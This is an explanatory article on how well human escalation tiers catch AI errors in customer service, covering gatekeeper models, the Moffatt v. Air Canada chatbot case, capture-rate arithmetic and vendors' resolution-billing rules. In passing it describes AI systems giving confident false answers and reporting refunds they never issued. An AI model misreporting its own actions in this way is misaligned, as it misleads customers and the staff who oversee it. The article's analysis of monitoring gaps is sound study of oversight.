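# How much AI error human escalation tiers catch in customer service

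## How support tiers are meant to correct an AI's mistakes

Companies usually arrange their customer service in tiers. First-line staff answer every contact and settle the routine ones, such as a lost password or a late parcel. Harder cases go to specialists, who know one product well or have the authority to do more for the customer. Supervisors handle the cases that have gone badly. A customer who is still unhappy with the company's final answer can turn to an ombudsman, a regulator or a small-claims tribunal. Each step up costs more, so a company has good reason to settle as many cases as it can in the first tier.

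In many companies, the bottom tier is now an AI front line, which is an AI system that answers customers before any staff do. The human tier is the staff who take over or review the cases that the AI front line did not finish or got wrong.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this arrangement at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In the older version, a rule-based chatbot sorted enquiries by type, and whatever it did not resolve went to a human worker. In May 2024 Alibaba developed a system, built on a large language model, that can hold a conversation and carry out service tasks by itself. The company gave it only standardised issues, which made up less than a tenth of all chats at the time of a trial that August. A designated worker supervised each of those chats, could take it over and remained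 responsible for finishing it, while also answering other customers personally.

Other companies arrange the tiers differently. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, interviewed managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support desks for colleges and universities. Its staff and chatbots both take questions before experts at the client institution do, and at least one client had chosen the chatbot without the staff.

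A program that handles the first tier can take an almost unlimited number of enquiries for a fixed development cost, without a queue forming. Human agents with people waiting have a reason to hand over a stubborn case early, but a program without a queue can keep trying for as long as its developers let it. The human tier behind the program still takes the hard cases, but the company now also relies on it to correct the AI's mistakes. How well this safeguard works depends on the capture rate, which is the number of AI errors the human tier corrects divided by all AI errors, including those nobody reported.

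### What can go wrong, and how a case moves up

An AI error can take four forms. At an online shop that accepts returns within 30 days, telling a customer that the limit is 60 days is a wrong answer, and turning away a return on day 12 is a wrong refusal. A wrong decision is a ruling on the customer's case that the rules do not support, such as a $20 refund for a broken lamp when the policy grants the full $90. The AI can also report an action it has not taken, such as telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment system has no record of one.

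Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a person, and it can start in four ways. The customer can ask for a person. The AI can hand over the case itself, either because it has run out of things to try or because its instructions reserve the topic for staff. A separate monitoring program can flag the conversation, or a supervisor who is reading along can step in. On Taobao, software tracked the AI's chats and escalated those with a raised risk of failure, and supervising workers could also take over on their own judgment.

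Tiered support assumes that later tiers correct the mistakes of earlier ones. This seems too obvious to need evidence, and some academic work on tiered support starts from the same assumption.

### The gatekeeper model

The gatekeeper model is the standard description of tiered support among operations researchers, who study how to staff and run services. Shumsky and Pinker described an early version in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (2003). A first server, the gatekeeper, diagnoses the customer's problem, may try to solve it, and may refer the customer to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. The model fits many jobs, including two that Freeman, Savva and Scholtes mention in *Gatekeepers at Work*, the nurse who can call a doctor and the waiter who can call a sommelier.

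The firm has to decide how often the gatekeeper should refer customers to experts. Too many referrals overload the expensive experts, and too few leave customers sitting through failed attempts. Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2005), in *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre*, look for the staffing levels and referral rates that minimise the combined cost of staff, customers' waiting time and "mistreatment". Lee, Pinker and Shumsky (2012), in *Outsourcing a two-level service process*, use the same sum and define mistreatment as unsuccessful attempts by the gatekeeper. These models therefore count the gatekeeper's failures as a cost but have no separate term for an expert's failures.

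Dada and colleagues extend the model to a chatbot gatekeeper. The gatekeeper works down an ordered list of solutions, each with a handling time and a probability of resolving the request if the earlier ones have failed. After a failed attempt, a human gatekeeper can try the next solution, make a "warm" transfer (introducing the customer to the expert and passing on the details) or make a "cold" one (dropping the customer into the expert's queue). A chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so it makes every attempt its developers have programmed, and if all of them fail it must transfer the customer cold.

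The model's payoffs assume that the expert resolves every transferred case. The firm earns revenue *r* when it resolves a request and pays a fee *c* when it transfers one, so a transferred case brings in *r* − *c*. The fee is higher for a cold transfer than for a warm one. The model does not multiply *r* by a probability that the expert succeeds. Dada and colleagues also state that any customer admitted to the service "is assured of request resolution".

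Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) make the same assumption explicit in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, which uses an experiment with human participants to study why customers are reluctant to start with a bot. Participants chose between two channels. In one, they waited in line for a live agent, who always resolved the request. In the other, they reached a chatbot at once, but it succeeded only 25% to 75% of the time, and after a failure they had to wait for a live agent, who again always succeeded. Kagan and colleagues say they simplified this to keep the choices manageable for participants. In their own survey of 400 people, respondents who had dealt with a live agent said the agent resolved the request in only roughly 79% to 87% of cases, against 34% to 42% for chatbots.

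Kagan and colleagues note that in practice between 13% and 21% of the requests a live agent handles may go on to a second expert. Those figures are exactly what remains after subtracting 87% and 79% from 100%. The model therefore seems to treat every request the first agent failed to resolve as one that someone else could take on, which leaves out customers who gave up.

The later paper *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) relaxes the certainty a little. In its model, a person working on a case finishes it in any given time slot with a probability of at most 1, and otherwise keeps working on it. Staff can therefore be slow, but they still cannot be wrong, because a case leaves their queue only when it is complete.

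The models still work well for the capacity questions they were built to answer, such as how many people to put on a night shift. Hasija and colleagues find that when waiting is costly, a firm should let customers go straight to experts unless its gatekeepers are highly skilled. In simulations with room for six waiting customers, Dada and colleagues find that handing cases over once the waiting room is half full earns nearly as much as the best policy available. Kagan and colleagues estimate that better information for customers and a faster queue after a chatbot failure could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in moderately busy systems.

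These models are poor evidence that people catch the AI's errors, because they leave out wrong answers that the customer accepts. In the model of Montanari and colleagues, a request either leaves the system because the chatbot succeeded or joins the human queue because it failed. A variant of the chatbot experiment comes closest to including wrong answers, since its bot always offered a solution, right or wrong, instead of admitting when it had none. But the odds and waits were unchanged, so participants given a wrong solution lost time, got annoyed and then went on to the live agent, and none left believing the wrong solution.

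Some invented numbers show how much this leaves out. Montanari and colleagues give a condition for a human queue that staff can keep up with:

Σ λₖ(1 − pₖ)/μₖ ≤ 1

Here λₖ is the share of requests that are of type *k*, pₖ is the chatbot's success rate on them at full effort, and μₖ is the chance that a person finishes one in a single time slot. Suppose there is only one type of request, one arrives per slot, and the chatbot appears to succeed 60% of the time. Forty requests in every hundred then go to staff, who can keep up if a case takes them 2.5 slots or less on average. Now suppose ten of the sixty apparent successes were wrong answers that the customers believed. The same forty requests reach the queue, so the staffing plan is still correct. But ten customers in every hundred are relying on an error that staff won't see unless those customers come back.

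Transfer figures from real call centres have the same gap, and had it before AI arrived. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) studied a mid-size American bank where individual first-line agents passed on between 3.8% and 36.9% of calls about access to online banking. Within six months of managers introducing a scorecard that tied bonuses partly to transfer decisions, the median agent's rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9%. The agents may have been solving more problems themselves, or they may have been holding on to callers they should have passed up. The transfer rate doesn't show which, because it measures only how often the first tier passed on a case.

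### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, traces the whole path of an AI error in dated steps. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for travel after a death in the family. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of program the chatbot was.) The chatbot wrongly replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on Air Canada's own site, where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

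Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day to find out how large the discount might be, and a representative put the fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative discussed whether Moffatt could claim the discount afterwards. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought the outbound ticket that day for $794.98 and a return ticket on 16 November for $845.38.

On 17 November Moffatt applied for the reduced fare, well within the 90 days. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails over the following months, and Moffatt learned from Air Canada's employees that the airline did not allow such claims. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the linked page, and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still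 got no refund. At some point the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept.

The correction came from outside the company on 14 February 2024, a year and six days after that email, when the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that the right information was available elsewhere on its site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

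Moffatt reached a person twice, but neither contact put things right, for different reasons. The first was a telephone call on the day of the error, when a correction would have cost Air Canada nothing and would have come before Moffatt bought the return ticket. But Moffatt did not know there was an error and asked about something else, so the representative had no particular reason to check the chatbot's advice. By February, the staff knew exactly what had gone wrong. They marked the chatbot for an update, which would help future customers, but did not compensate Moffatt for the loss. A company that counted only whether the case had reached a person who understood it would have recorded a success.

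One case cannot show how often this happens, and this one is on record only because Moffatt pursued it for fifteen months over a few hundred dollars. Even the tribunal, the last tier, seems to have made two arithmetic errors. The two ticket prices in its decision add up to $1,640.36, but it used a total of $1,630.36. It also put the discounted outbound fare at $474.23, although the parts it lists add up to $464.23. Both errors favour the airline, and on the decision's own figures the damages should have been $20 higher.

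## Calculating the capture rate, and why reported rates do not show it

For a customer's complaint to put an AI error right, four things have to happen in turn. The customer notices the error, asks for a person and reaches one, and that person then corrects it. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the capture rate by the customer's route:

P(notices) × P(asks, given noticing) × P(reaches a person, given asking) × P(corrected, given reaching a person)

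Each probability after the first covers only the customers who got through the previous step. They are not a representative sample of everyone the AI misled, because customers are more likely to notice some errors than others, and more likely to ask for a person about some than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes 1,000 wrong refusals and gives 4,000 wrong answers. People look closely at a refusal, so 80% of the refused customers notice the error, compared with only 5% of those given a wrong answer. That is 800 plus 200 customers, or 20% of the 5,000. Among those who notice, 60% of the refused customers and 10% of the others ask for a person. That is 480 plus 20, or half of the 1,000 who noticed.

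A company might instead try to estimate the asking step by surveying all 5,000 customers, telling them about the mistake and asking what they would do. If they answered accurately, 600 of the refused customers and 400 of the others, or 20% of all customers, would say they'd ask for a person. Multiplying that 20% by the 20% who notice predicts 200 requests, but the real number is 500. The last step has the same problem. Staff's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often they correct an AI error, because those cases may be harder or easier than the rest.

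Some errors reach staff without the customer complaining. Let *v* be the share of errors that reach staff by the customer's route (the first three probabilities multiplied together), *m* the share of the remaining errors that reach them some other way, and *c* the share of arriving errors that staff correct. Then:

capture rate = [*v* + (1 − *v*) × *m*] × *c*

The factor (1 − *v*) avoids double-counting errors that a customer complains about and a program also flags. Errors that staff find by chance belong in *m* too. The chatbot's error in Moffatt's case would have counted there if the representative on his first call to Air Canada had happened to check the chatbot's advice. Complaints and flagged cases need separate values of *c* if staff correct complaints more reliably, which seems plausible because a complaining customer can explain what is wrong.

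### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. An AI front line handles 100,000 conversations and gets 5,000 of them wrong. Customers notice 20% of the errors, which is 1,000. Half of those customers ask for a person, and 80% of the 500 who ask get through, so 400 errors reach staff through customer requests. Monitoring flags 10% of the other 4,600 errors, which sends staff another 460. Staff correct 75% of these 860 errors, which is 645. The capture rate is 645 divided by 5,000, or 12.9%.

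Staff correct three quarters of the AI errors they see, but 4,140 errors never reach them, so even if they corrected every error they saw, the capture rate would rise only to 17.2%. The table shows the effect of changing one input while holding the others constant. It also includes 9,140 conversations that went to staff although the AI had answered correctly, for instance because the customer preferred a person or the topic was reserved for staff.

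| Change to the invented inputs | AI errors reaching staff | Capture rate | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Everyone who asks gets through | 950 | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Staff correct every error they see | 860 | 17.2% | 10.0% |
| Twice as many customers notice | 1,220 | 18.3% | 10.4% |
| Monitoring flags 20% instead of 10% | 1,320 | 19.8% | 10.5% |

The last row favors monitoring, since a program that flags twice as many errors will probably flag more good answers too. Even so, the biggest gains in this example come from finding more errors, and a company that spends its whole budget on training reviewers cannot raise its capture rate above 17.2%. The order could change with different inputs. If most errors already reached staff, for example, better reviewing would be the obvious place to spend.

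The company in the example has 10,000 escalations and reports an escalation rate of 10%. Its capture rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because those escalations could include none, some or all of the 5,000 errors.

### Escalation, containment and deflection

The containment rate is the percentage of conversations that end without going to a person. If 10% go to a person, the containment rate is 90%. Managers like a high containment rate because every contained conversation saves staff time, but the rate can fall when human agents catch more errors. When twice as many customers notice errors in the example, the capture rate rises from 12.9% to 18.3% and containment falls from 90% to 89.6%, which a manager with a containment target would record as a small setback.

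The deflection rate, the share of enquiries that never reach a human agent, is broader still. It can include people who opened the chat window, read a help article and closed the window. *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a marketing guide for Fin, the AI agent sold by the customer-service software company Intercom, criticises both deflection and containment rates. It objects that containment counts customers who gave up in frustration as well as those who left satisfied.

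That is correct, but a third kind of customer leaves satisfied with a wrong answer. In the example, the 90,000 contained conversations include 4,140 errors. Most of the customers affected don't know that anything is wrong, while the others know but have given up, or asked for a person and never got one.

### What Intercom counts as a resolution

Many vendors prefer to advertise a resolution rate, which is meant to measure solved problems. Intercom puts Fin's average at 76% across 12,000 client companies. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and as assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. For companies that use another vendor's helpdesk software, Fin's terms set the wait for an assumed resolution at 24 hours without a reply. Intercom charges the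 client company $0.99 for either kind.

A conversation counts as a resolution only if Fin gave an actual answer, so a reply to a greeting is not enough. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never responds, Intercom records the chat as abandoned and charges nothing. A conversation normally does not count if the customer says the problem is still there or asks for a person. It also does not count if Fin detects that the customer is frustrated and hands them over. If Fin does not detect the frustration and the customer leaves, Intercom charges for an assumed resolution.

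Intercom also withdraws a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. If the customer telephones three days later instead, the resolution still counts. In May 2026, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (Osmundsen, 2026) asked Intercom to report recontact (a customer's return about the same issue within a set period) when it happens in a new conversation. Intercom marked the request as released in June. That November, a contributor replying to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026) pointed out that Intercom's resolution reporting still covers only contacts made through Intercom.

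Two of the finer rules directly affect the capture rate, and one of them covers customers who ask for a person. Sher promises that Intercom won't charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point, but then describes an exception. A client company can have Fin collect information before the handover, and if the customer goes quiet at that stage, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. A customer could therefore notice an error, ask for help, give up on the questions and be counted as an AI success. Fin's terms for other helpdesks treat a request for a person as unresolved and don't mention this exception.

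The other rule concerns staff who step in unasked. If Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help, the conversation remains a Fin resolution even when a member of staff joins, takes the case or closes it. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) describes this happening at a firm that makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums. When staff saw Fin give a wrong answer to a customer with a queue of visitors waiting, they stepped in to correct it, and Intercom counted the case as resolved by Fin and charged for it. To avoid the fee, staff would have had to let the customer try every wrong step first. By bosbeest's account, Intercom designed the rule this way because a client could otherwise avoid the fee by interrupting after every good answer. That concern is fair, but the rule means that a human correction, which belongs in the numerator of the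 capture rate, is counted as an AI success.

In May 2025 Intercom told clients at an event that a staff reply would cancel the charge, but its staff then withdrew the statement in a reply to bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Intercom now describes a "Take over from Fin" option and reports conversations taken over that way as escalated. A client company that wants accurate figures should have its staff use this option where they can.

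Intercom bills for more kinds of resolution than its marketing suggests. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation AI Pricing* promises that Fin counts only resolutions in which the customer's issue was "confirmed solved", but Intercom also charges for assumed resolutions. Scott, in *Building a 1st Time Right Metric*, reported that 20% of one client's resolutions were confirmed and 80% assumed. Any client company can look up its own split, because Intercom's standard report has a separate chart for each type, as Sher shows in *Fin AI Agent reporting*.

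### How Zendesk and Salesforce count

Zendesk, another large vendor of customer-service software, introduced rules in 2024 that counted a conversation as an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation had confirmed that the bot's response was relevant. This check excludes irrelevant answers but can still let through wrong ones, because a bot that gives a customer the wrong return limit has still addressed the question. Ada, a smaller vendor, rightly requires the answer to be accurate as well, but its figure is only as reliable as the method used to assess accuracy.

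In May 2026 Zendesk divided its resolutions into two categories, contained and verified. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) defines a contained resolution as a meaningful request that the AI handled without human involvement or follow-up. A verified resolution also needs signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory, and Zendesk charges clients only for verified resolutions. According to Fin, a competitor, Zendesk charges $1.50 per verified resolution on committed volume and $2.00 beyond it.

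The split is useful because a client can now see how many conversations ended without any such signal. But Zendesk changed the headline rate at the same time. The old rate was verified resolutions divided by all conversations, and the new one adds contained resolutions to the numerator. In an invented month with 1,000 conversations, of which 500 end in verified resolutions and 200 in contained ones, the reported rate would go from 50% to 70% with no change in what the AI did. Zendesk warned clients that they might see an increase, and recalculated up to two years of past figures to match. Anyone comparing the new dashboard with a report made before the change could still mistake the increase for better performance.

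Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, according to its *Agentforce Pricing*. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin reports the rule for what counts as a resolution, which he got from Prasad Raje, the senior vice-president responsible for the product. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also either end without an escalation or finish with explicitly positive feedback. If the customer gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a person, the conversation counts as resolved when the session times out, after two hours in a messaging channel or ten minutes on the phone.

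Martin asked whether a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor counts as a success. Raje answered that Salesforce judges only what happens in the conversation and has "no visibility into why or what they do next". Martin reported in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* that when Salesforce launched the pricing, it promised not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's rule, Salesforce forgoes the charge only if the customer says they are unhappy or asks for a person before leaving.

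The choice of rule can more than double the reported rate. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović recounted 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn, a small vendor that competes with the others. Outlearn's AI closed 45.9% of them without a person and passed 5.7% to staff. In the remaining 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped after reading an answer. If Outlearn counted all of these as resolutions, it could advertise a rate of 94.3%. Jovanović has a product to sell and an interest in making a 46% rate look respectable, and nearly a third of the conversations came from a single month, but the arithmetic is correct. Nobody checked how many of the conversations in the 45.9% the AI closed with a wrong answer.

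Rival vendors disagree about whether to charge per resolution. In *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, Jiang (2024) argues for per-conversation pricing on behalf of Decagon, which sells both per-conversation and per-resolution plans, and warns that an upset user who leaves can be counted as a resolution. Intercom replies that a vendor paid per conversation earns the same whether or not its AI solves anything. Both criticisms are right, but when the customer believes the AI's error, the vendor gets paid under either scheme. If every contained conversation in the worked example counted as a resolution at Fin's price, the client would pay about $4,100 for the 4,140 wrong ones.

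### Does silence mean success?

The vendors have a reasonable case for counting a customer's silence as a resolution. People with an unsolved problem have more reason to write again than people who got what they wanted. Someone who asks for a shop's opening hours and gets them will usually just close the window, so requiring a thank-you would class many successful conversations as failures. SparrowDesk, a small vendor, similarly argues that counting silence after relevant information as a resolution lets its bills reflect successes that customers never confirm. Raje defends the Salesforce rule on the grounds that it is fixed and easy to check against a transcript, which keeps disputes down.

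None of the vendors, in setting out these rules, gives a measured figure for how many silent customers had their problem solved. The closest figure is second-hand. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* cites Gartner, a research firm, for surveys in which only 14% of customers felt that self-service had fully resolved their issue, while vendors reported 65%. The gap is weak evidence at best, because different people were answering different questions.

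Some Intercom users have checked Fin's resolutions themselves, on a very small scale. One contributor to the thread started by evidueMaker had audited them several times at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month, and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of those, the contributor wrote, Fin had given a good answer that the customer didn't follow or didn't like. By contrast, bosbeest read the 16 conversations, out of the firm's 40 with Fin over four weeks, that Intercom had marked as resolved, and judged that Fin had not solved 9 of them. (That would leave a true rate of 7 in 40, or 17.5%, although bosbeest gives it as 12.5%.) Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, reported that many conversations assumed to be resolved at another company were not, mostly those with complex or personal queries.

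These are anecdotes from people who chose to post on a forum, and their businesses differ. A firm whose customers mostly ask questions that the help pages already answer should expect better results than one supporting cameras in a crowded theme park. The audits also seem to have looked for different things. The reassuring one counted customers who were visibly struggling or who came back, while bosbeest's apparently included cases that staff had solved after Fin failed. Neither poster describes checking the answers given to contented customers against company policy, which would reveal errors that customers had believed.

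A customer may stop replying to the AI because they have the right answer, have given up, are phoning instead, believe a wrong answer, or are waiting for a refund that the AI reported but no payment system has issued. The transcripts can look identical. The vendors' argument is mostly about customers who gave up or went elsewhere, because they might complain about the count. Customers who believe a wrong answer or are waiting for the refund have no complaint yet, so waiting 24 or 72 hours for one does little good.

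Asking customers for confirmation doesn't solve this either. Another contributor to evidueMaker's thread pointed out that the customer with the missing refund can leave happy. That customer might well type "thanks", which would count as a confirmed resolution. Osmundsen warned that a customer may confirm an answer and later discover it was wrong.

Moffatt's chat with Air Canada would very probably have counted as resolved under Intercom's test. Moffatt's phone call and emails to the airline would not have reversed that, because neither reopened the same conversation. Under Intercom's terms, the airline would have paid $0.99 for the chatbot's answer, which eventually cost it $812.02.

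### Satisfaction scores

Customer satisfaction scores usually come from a short survey after the conversation. Fin's guide to resolution and deflection puts the response rate at around 2% to 8% of all conversations, so most customers' opinions are missing. Timing is a bigger problem for catching errors, because the survey arrives before the customer has tried to return an item or checked for a refund. A customer who still believes a wrong answer can give it full marks.

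In the worked example, the survey would reflect few of the AI's errors. Suppose 5% of customers answer it, and those who got a wrong answer are as likely to respond as anyone else. The company gets 5,000 replies, of which 250 come from customers the AI misled. Only a fifth of those customers noticed the error, so at most 50 replies, or 1% of the total, would reflect it, even though the error rate is 5%. Those replies would be mixed in with low scores from people who were annoyed about the wait or about a correct refusal.

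Intercom's alternative is its CX Score, in which an AI system rates every conversation from 1 to 5 and gives reasons such as "Negative user emotion" or "High Fin answer quality". This removes the problem of missing replies, and an AI grader may spot an answer that contradicts the help article it came from. But that comparison won't reveal an error if the article is out of date, and a transcript that ends with the customer saying thank you won't show that a refund was never paid. Intercom's standard report includes this score with the deflection, escalation and resolution rates, but has no chart for the number of wrong answers, which a client company would need to calculate a capture rate.

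## How many customers notice the error and ask for a person

Customers have to notice an error before they can ask for a correction. The worked example assumed that 20% of them do, but the real share is hard for a company to measure because customers who miss an error don't report it. One large study counted how often users react when an AI fails them, although it covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not customer service.

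### How often users react to a failure

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They sorted failures by the user's reaction. A failure is visible if the user corrects the AI, complains or repeats the request, and invisible if the user shows no overt reaction. A mixed conversation contains both, for example when a user corrects one mistake and misses another.

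AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models went through each conversation turn by turn and marked signals from a fixed list. Fifty signals described the AI's behaviour, such as a factual error or false confidence, and 13 described the user's, such as correcting the AI or abandoning a thread. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short report of those signals, without the transcript, to decide whether and how the conversation had failed. Potts and Sudhof tested this method against alternatives on 10,000 conversations. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels when they worked from the signals alone and on 86% when they worked from the transcripts alone.

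Opus found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that relies on overt signs of trouble would catch just 12% of failures, but it could flag up to 21%, because users also react to something in the mixed conversations.

The 63% includes answers that were merely off-target or inadequate, so it is not an error rate in the sense used for the capture rate. The 79% includes conversations in which the user sent only one message and so never reacted to the answer. These made up 63% of all the conversations, the same figure by coincidence. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, the invisible share of failures was 50%. This is probably the fairer comparison for customer service, because a customer with a problem such as a missing parcel has a reason to keep writing.

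The models behind WildChat are now old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the same requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The rerun is good evidence that newer models fail less often, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people notice the failures, because no user saw the new answers.

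Even in the original conversations, a user who didn't react may still have noticed the error. Potts and Sudhof divide the invisible failures into recurring patterns. In one of the most common, "the confidence trap", the AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. In the most common, "the walkaway", the user stops replying with the problem unsolved, and many of these users presumably knew that the answer was no good. In a company's chat, the first kind of customer wouldn't notice the error, while the second would notice it but not ask for a person. The study therefore gives a minimum for noticing. If the labels are right, users noticed at least one problem in at least 21% of failed conversations, and in about half of the longer ones.

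It is harder to tell whether the labels are right, because the 94% measures how often two AI models agreed, and both could make the same mistakes. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 transcripts while working out the categories, but they point out that thoroughly checking a single conversation can take a person extensive research.

The minimum might not carry over to customer service either. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can run the code to check it. A customer who asks a shop's AI about the shop's returns policy can't check the answer that way, and may reasonably think the AI is the authority. But customers usually have money at stake and know some of the facts better than the AI does. Potts and Sudhof's data can't show which effect is larger. The data also don't cover requests for a person, because ChatGPT had no staff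 to pass the user to.

### Errors that show at once, later or never

Customers notice an error immediately when it contradicts what they can see, such as when the AI says a parcel is still in the warehouse after it has been delivered. A wrong refusal is harder to notice because the customer has to know the rule. A customer refused a return on day 12 can object if the receipt says 30 days, but one who has lost the receipt may assume the AI has the rule right.

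Other customers will object to a refusal just because they dislike it, and some of them will turn out to be right. An estimate of how many customers notice errors should include those customers, because a staff member can correct the error whether the customer quoted the policy or only felt unfairly treated. The drawback is that staff will also hear from customers who were correctly refused.

Customers often don't notice an error for days or weeks. If the AI reports a refund but never issues it, the customer has no reason to doubt it until they check their bank account. If the AI wrongly promises 60 days to return an item, the customer might find out on day 45, when the shop sends the parcel back. By then the company has already counted the conversation as resolved, and if the customer phones, it can record the AI's error as a new problem with a return. When an error is discovered late, less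 of it can be corrected. Moffatt had already paid for both flights before learning that Air Canada did not allow claims after travel.

Customers never notice the remaining errors. Suppose an AI tells a passenger that a cancelled flight carries no right to compensation when it does. The passenger books another flight and forgets about it. Or suppose the AI refunds $20 for the broken lamp when the policy grants $90. A customer who has never read the policy might be pleased with the $20. Waiting longer for a complaint won't help in these cases, because staff will learn of the error only if someone other than the customer finds it.

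Research on complaints has long had to leave out problems that customers are unlikely to notice. For *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, Best and Andreasen (1977) interviewed 2,419 people in 34 American cities by telephone about 34 kinds of product and service. They warn that consumers can hardly detect many serious defects, such as a harmful substance in food or an unnecessary operation, and they exclude these from the study.

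Best and Andreasen's results also show that noticing a problem depends on the customer as well as the defect. Households of the lowest socioeconomic status reported problems (other than high prices) with 15.8% of the kinds of purchase they had made, compared with 21.6% for the highest. Best and Andreasen think it very unlikely that poorer households were buying better goods, and suggest that these households either expected shoddy goods or felt powerless to object. Households that talked at home about topics such as food labelling and consumer law also reported more problems, especially if they were better off. A company whose customers are mostly professional buyers can therefore expect to hear about more of its AI's errors than one whose customers have never seen the terms and conditions. A company that relies on complaints to find errors will also correct more of them for customers who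 know their rights.

People complained more often about obvious problems. Of the service problems they mentioned without prompting, they had complained about 64.8% of those that were plain to see, such as a wrong bill or a late delivery, and 46.5% of those that were a matter of judgment, such as poor workmanship. So customers are probably less likely to report an AI error that is easy to miss, because fewer of them notice it and those who do are less sure it is an error.

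### Errors in the customer's favour

An AI can also be too generous. It might refund $90 when the policy allows $20, or accept a return that came three weeks late. The customer may not notice, and reporting the error would cost them money, so the company should expect almost no complaints about such errors.

This makes complaints a lopsided sample of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI pays 100 customers too little and another 100 too much. If 30 of the underpaid customers complain and none of the overpaid ones do, all the errors the company hears about are underpayments. A manager relying on those complaints would probably loosen the AI's instructions, even though its errors were evenly balanced, and the company would then pay out more in excess refunds that nobody reports. The company can find the overpayments by checking its payment records.

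Some errors favour the customer at first, such as the chatbot's reply to Moffatt or a mistaken promise of 60 days for returns. The customer discovers the error, and has a reason to complain, only if the company refuses to honour the answer. Otherwise the error stays hidden and the company bears the cost.

### Do dissatisfied customers complain?

Estimates of how many customers complain after noticing a problem vary widely. A popular claim is that almost none do, and *Dealing with Customer Complaints*, in the textbook *Marketing Management*, puts the share of dissatisfied customers who complain at about 5%. *Key Findings & Implications from the 2020 National Customer Rage Study*, by the consulting firm Customer Care Measurement & Consulting (CCMC, 2020), found that 72% of American households with a problem had complained. The same researchers originated CCMC's surveys and some of the low figures.

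Those researchers worked for TARP, a firm that did a study for the White House in 1976. TARP's interviewers visited 2,513 households and asked about the most serious problem each had had with a product or service in the past year (Grainer, Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2017, *When Will We Ever Learn*). Marc Grainer and John Goodman wrote the study (CCMC, 2023, *2023 National Customer Rage Study*). From 2003 CCMC repeated the core questions every few years, at first by telephone and later with an online panel of about a thousand people. The share of households reporting a problem rose from 32% in 1976 to 66% in 2020, and reached 77% in the eleventh survey (Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2025, *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey*). That summary gives no share of complainants for 2025, so the 72% dates from before companies had customers talk to large language models.

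The low figures count only complaints that reach management or headquarters. A fact sheet from the US Office of Consumer Affairs, *Consumer Relation Facts for Business*, cites TARP's figure that for every complaint to headquarters, another 26 consumers have problems, which makes the complaint rate one in 27, or just under 4%. *In the Mind of the Complaining Customer*, a chapter of the book *A Complaint Is a Gift*, gives TARP's range as 1% to 5% for complaints to management or headquarters. It adds that about another 45% of dissatisfied customers complain to frontline staff. The popular claim probably arose when people repeated the small number and dropped the words "to headquarters".

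| Source | Problems counted | Share that led to a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| *A Complaint Is a Gift*, citing TARP | Complaints to management or headquarters only | 1% to 5% |
| *A Complaint Is a Gift*, citing TARP | Complaints to customer-facing staff | About 45% |
| Best and Andreasen, 1975 interviews | Every problem noticed, including high prices | 30.7% |
| Best and Andreasen, 1975 interviews | Every problem noticed, except those only about price | 42.3% |
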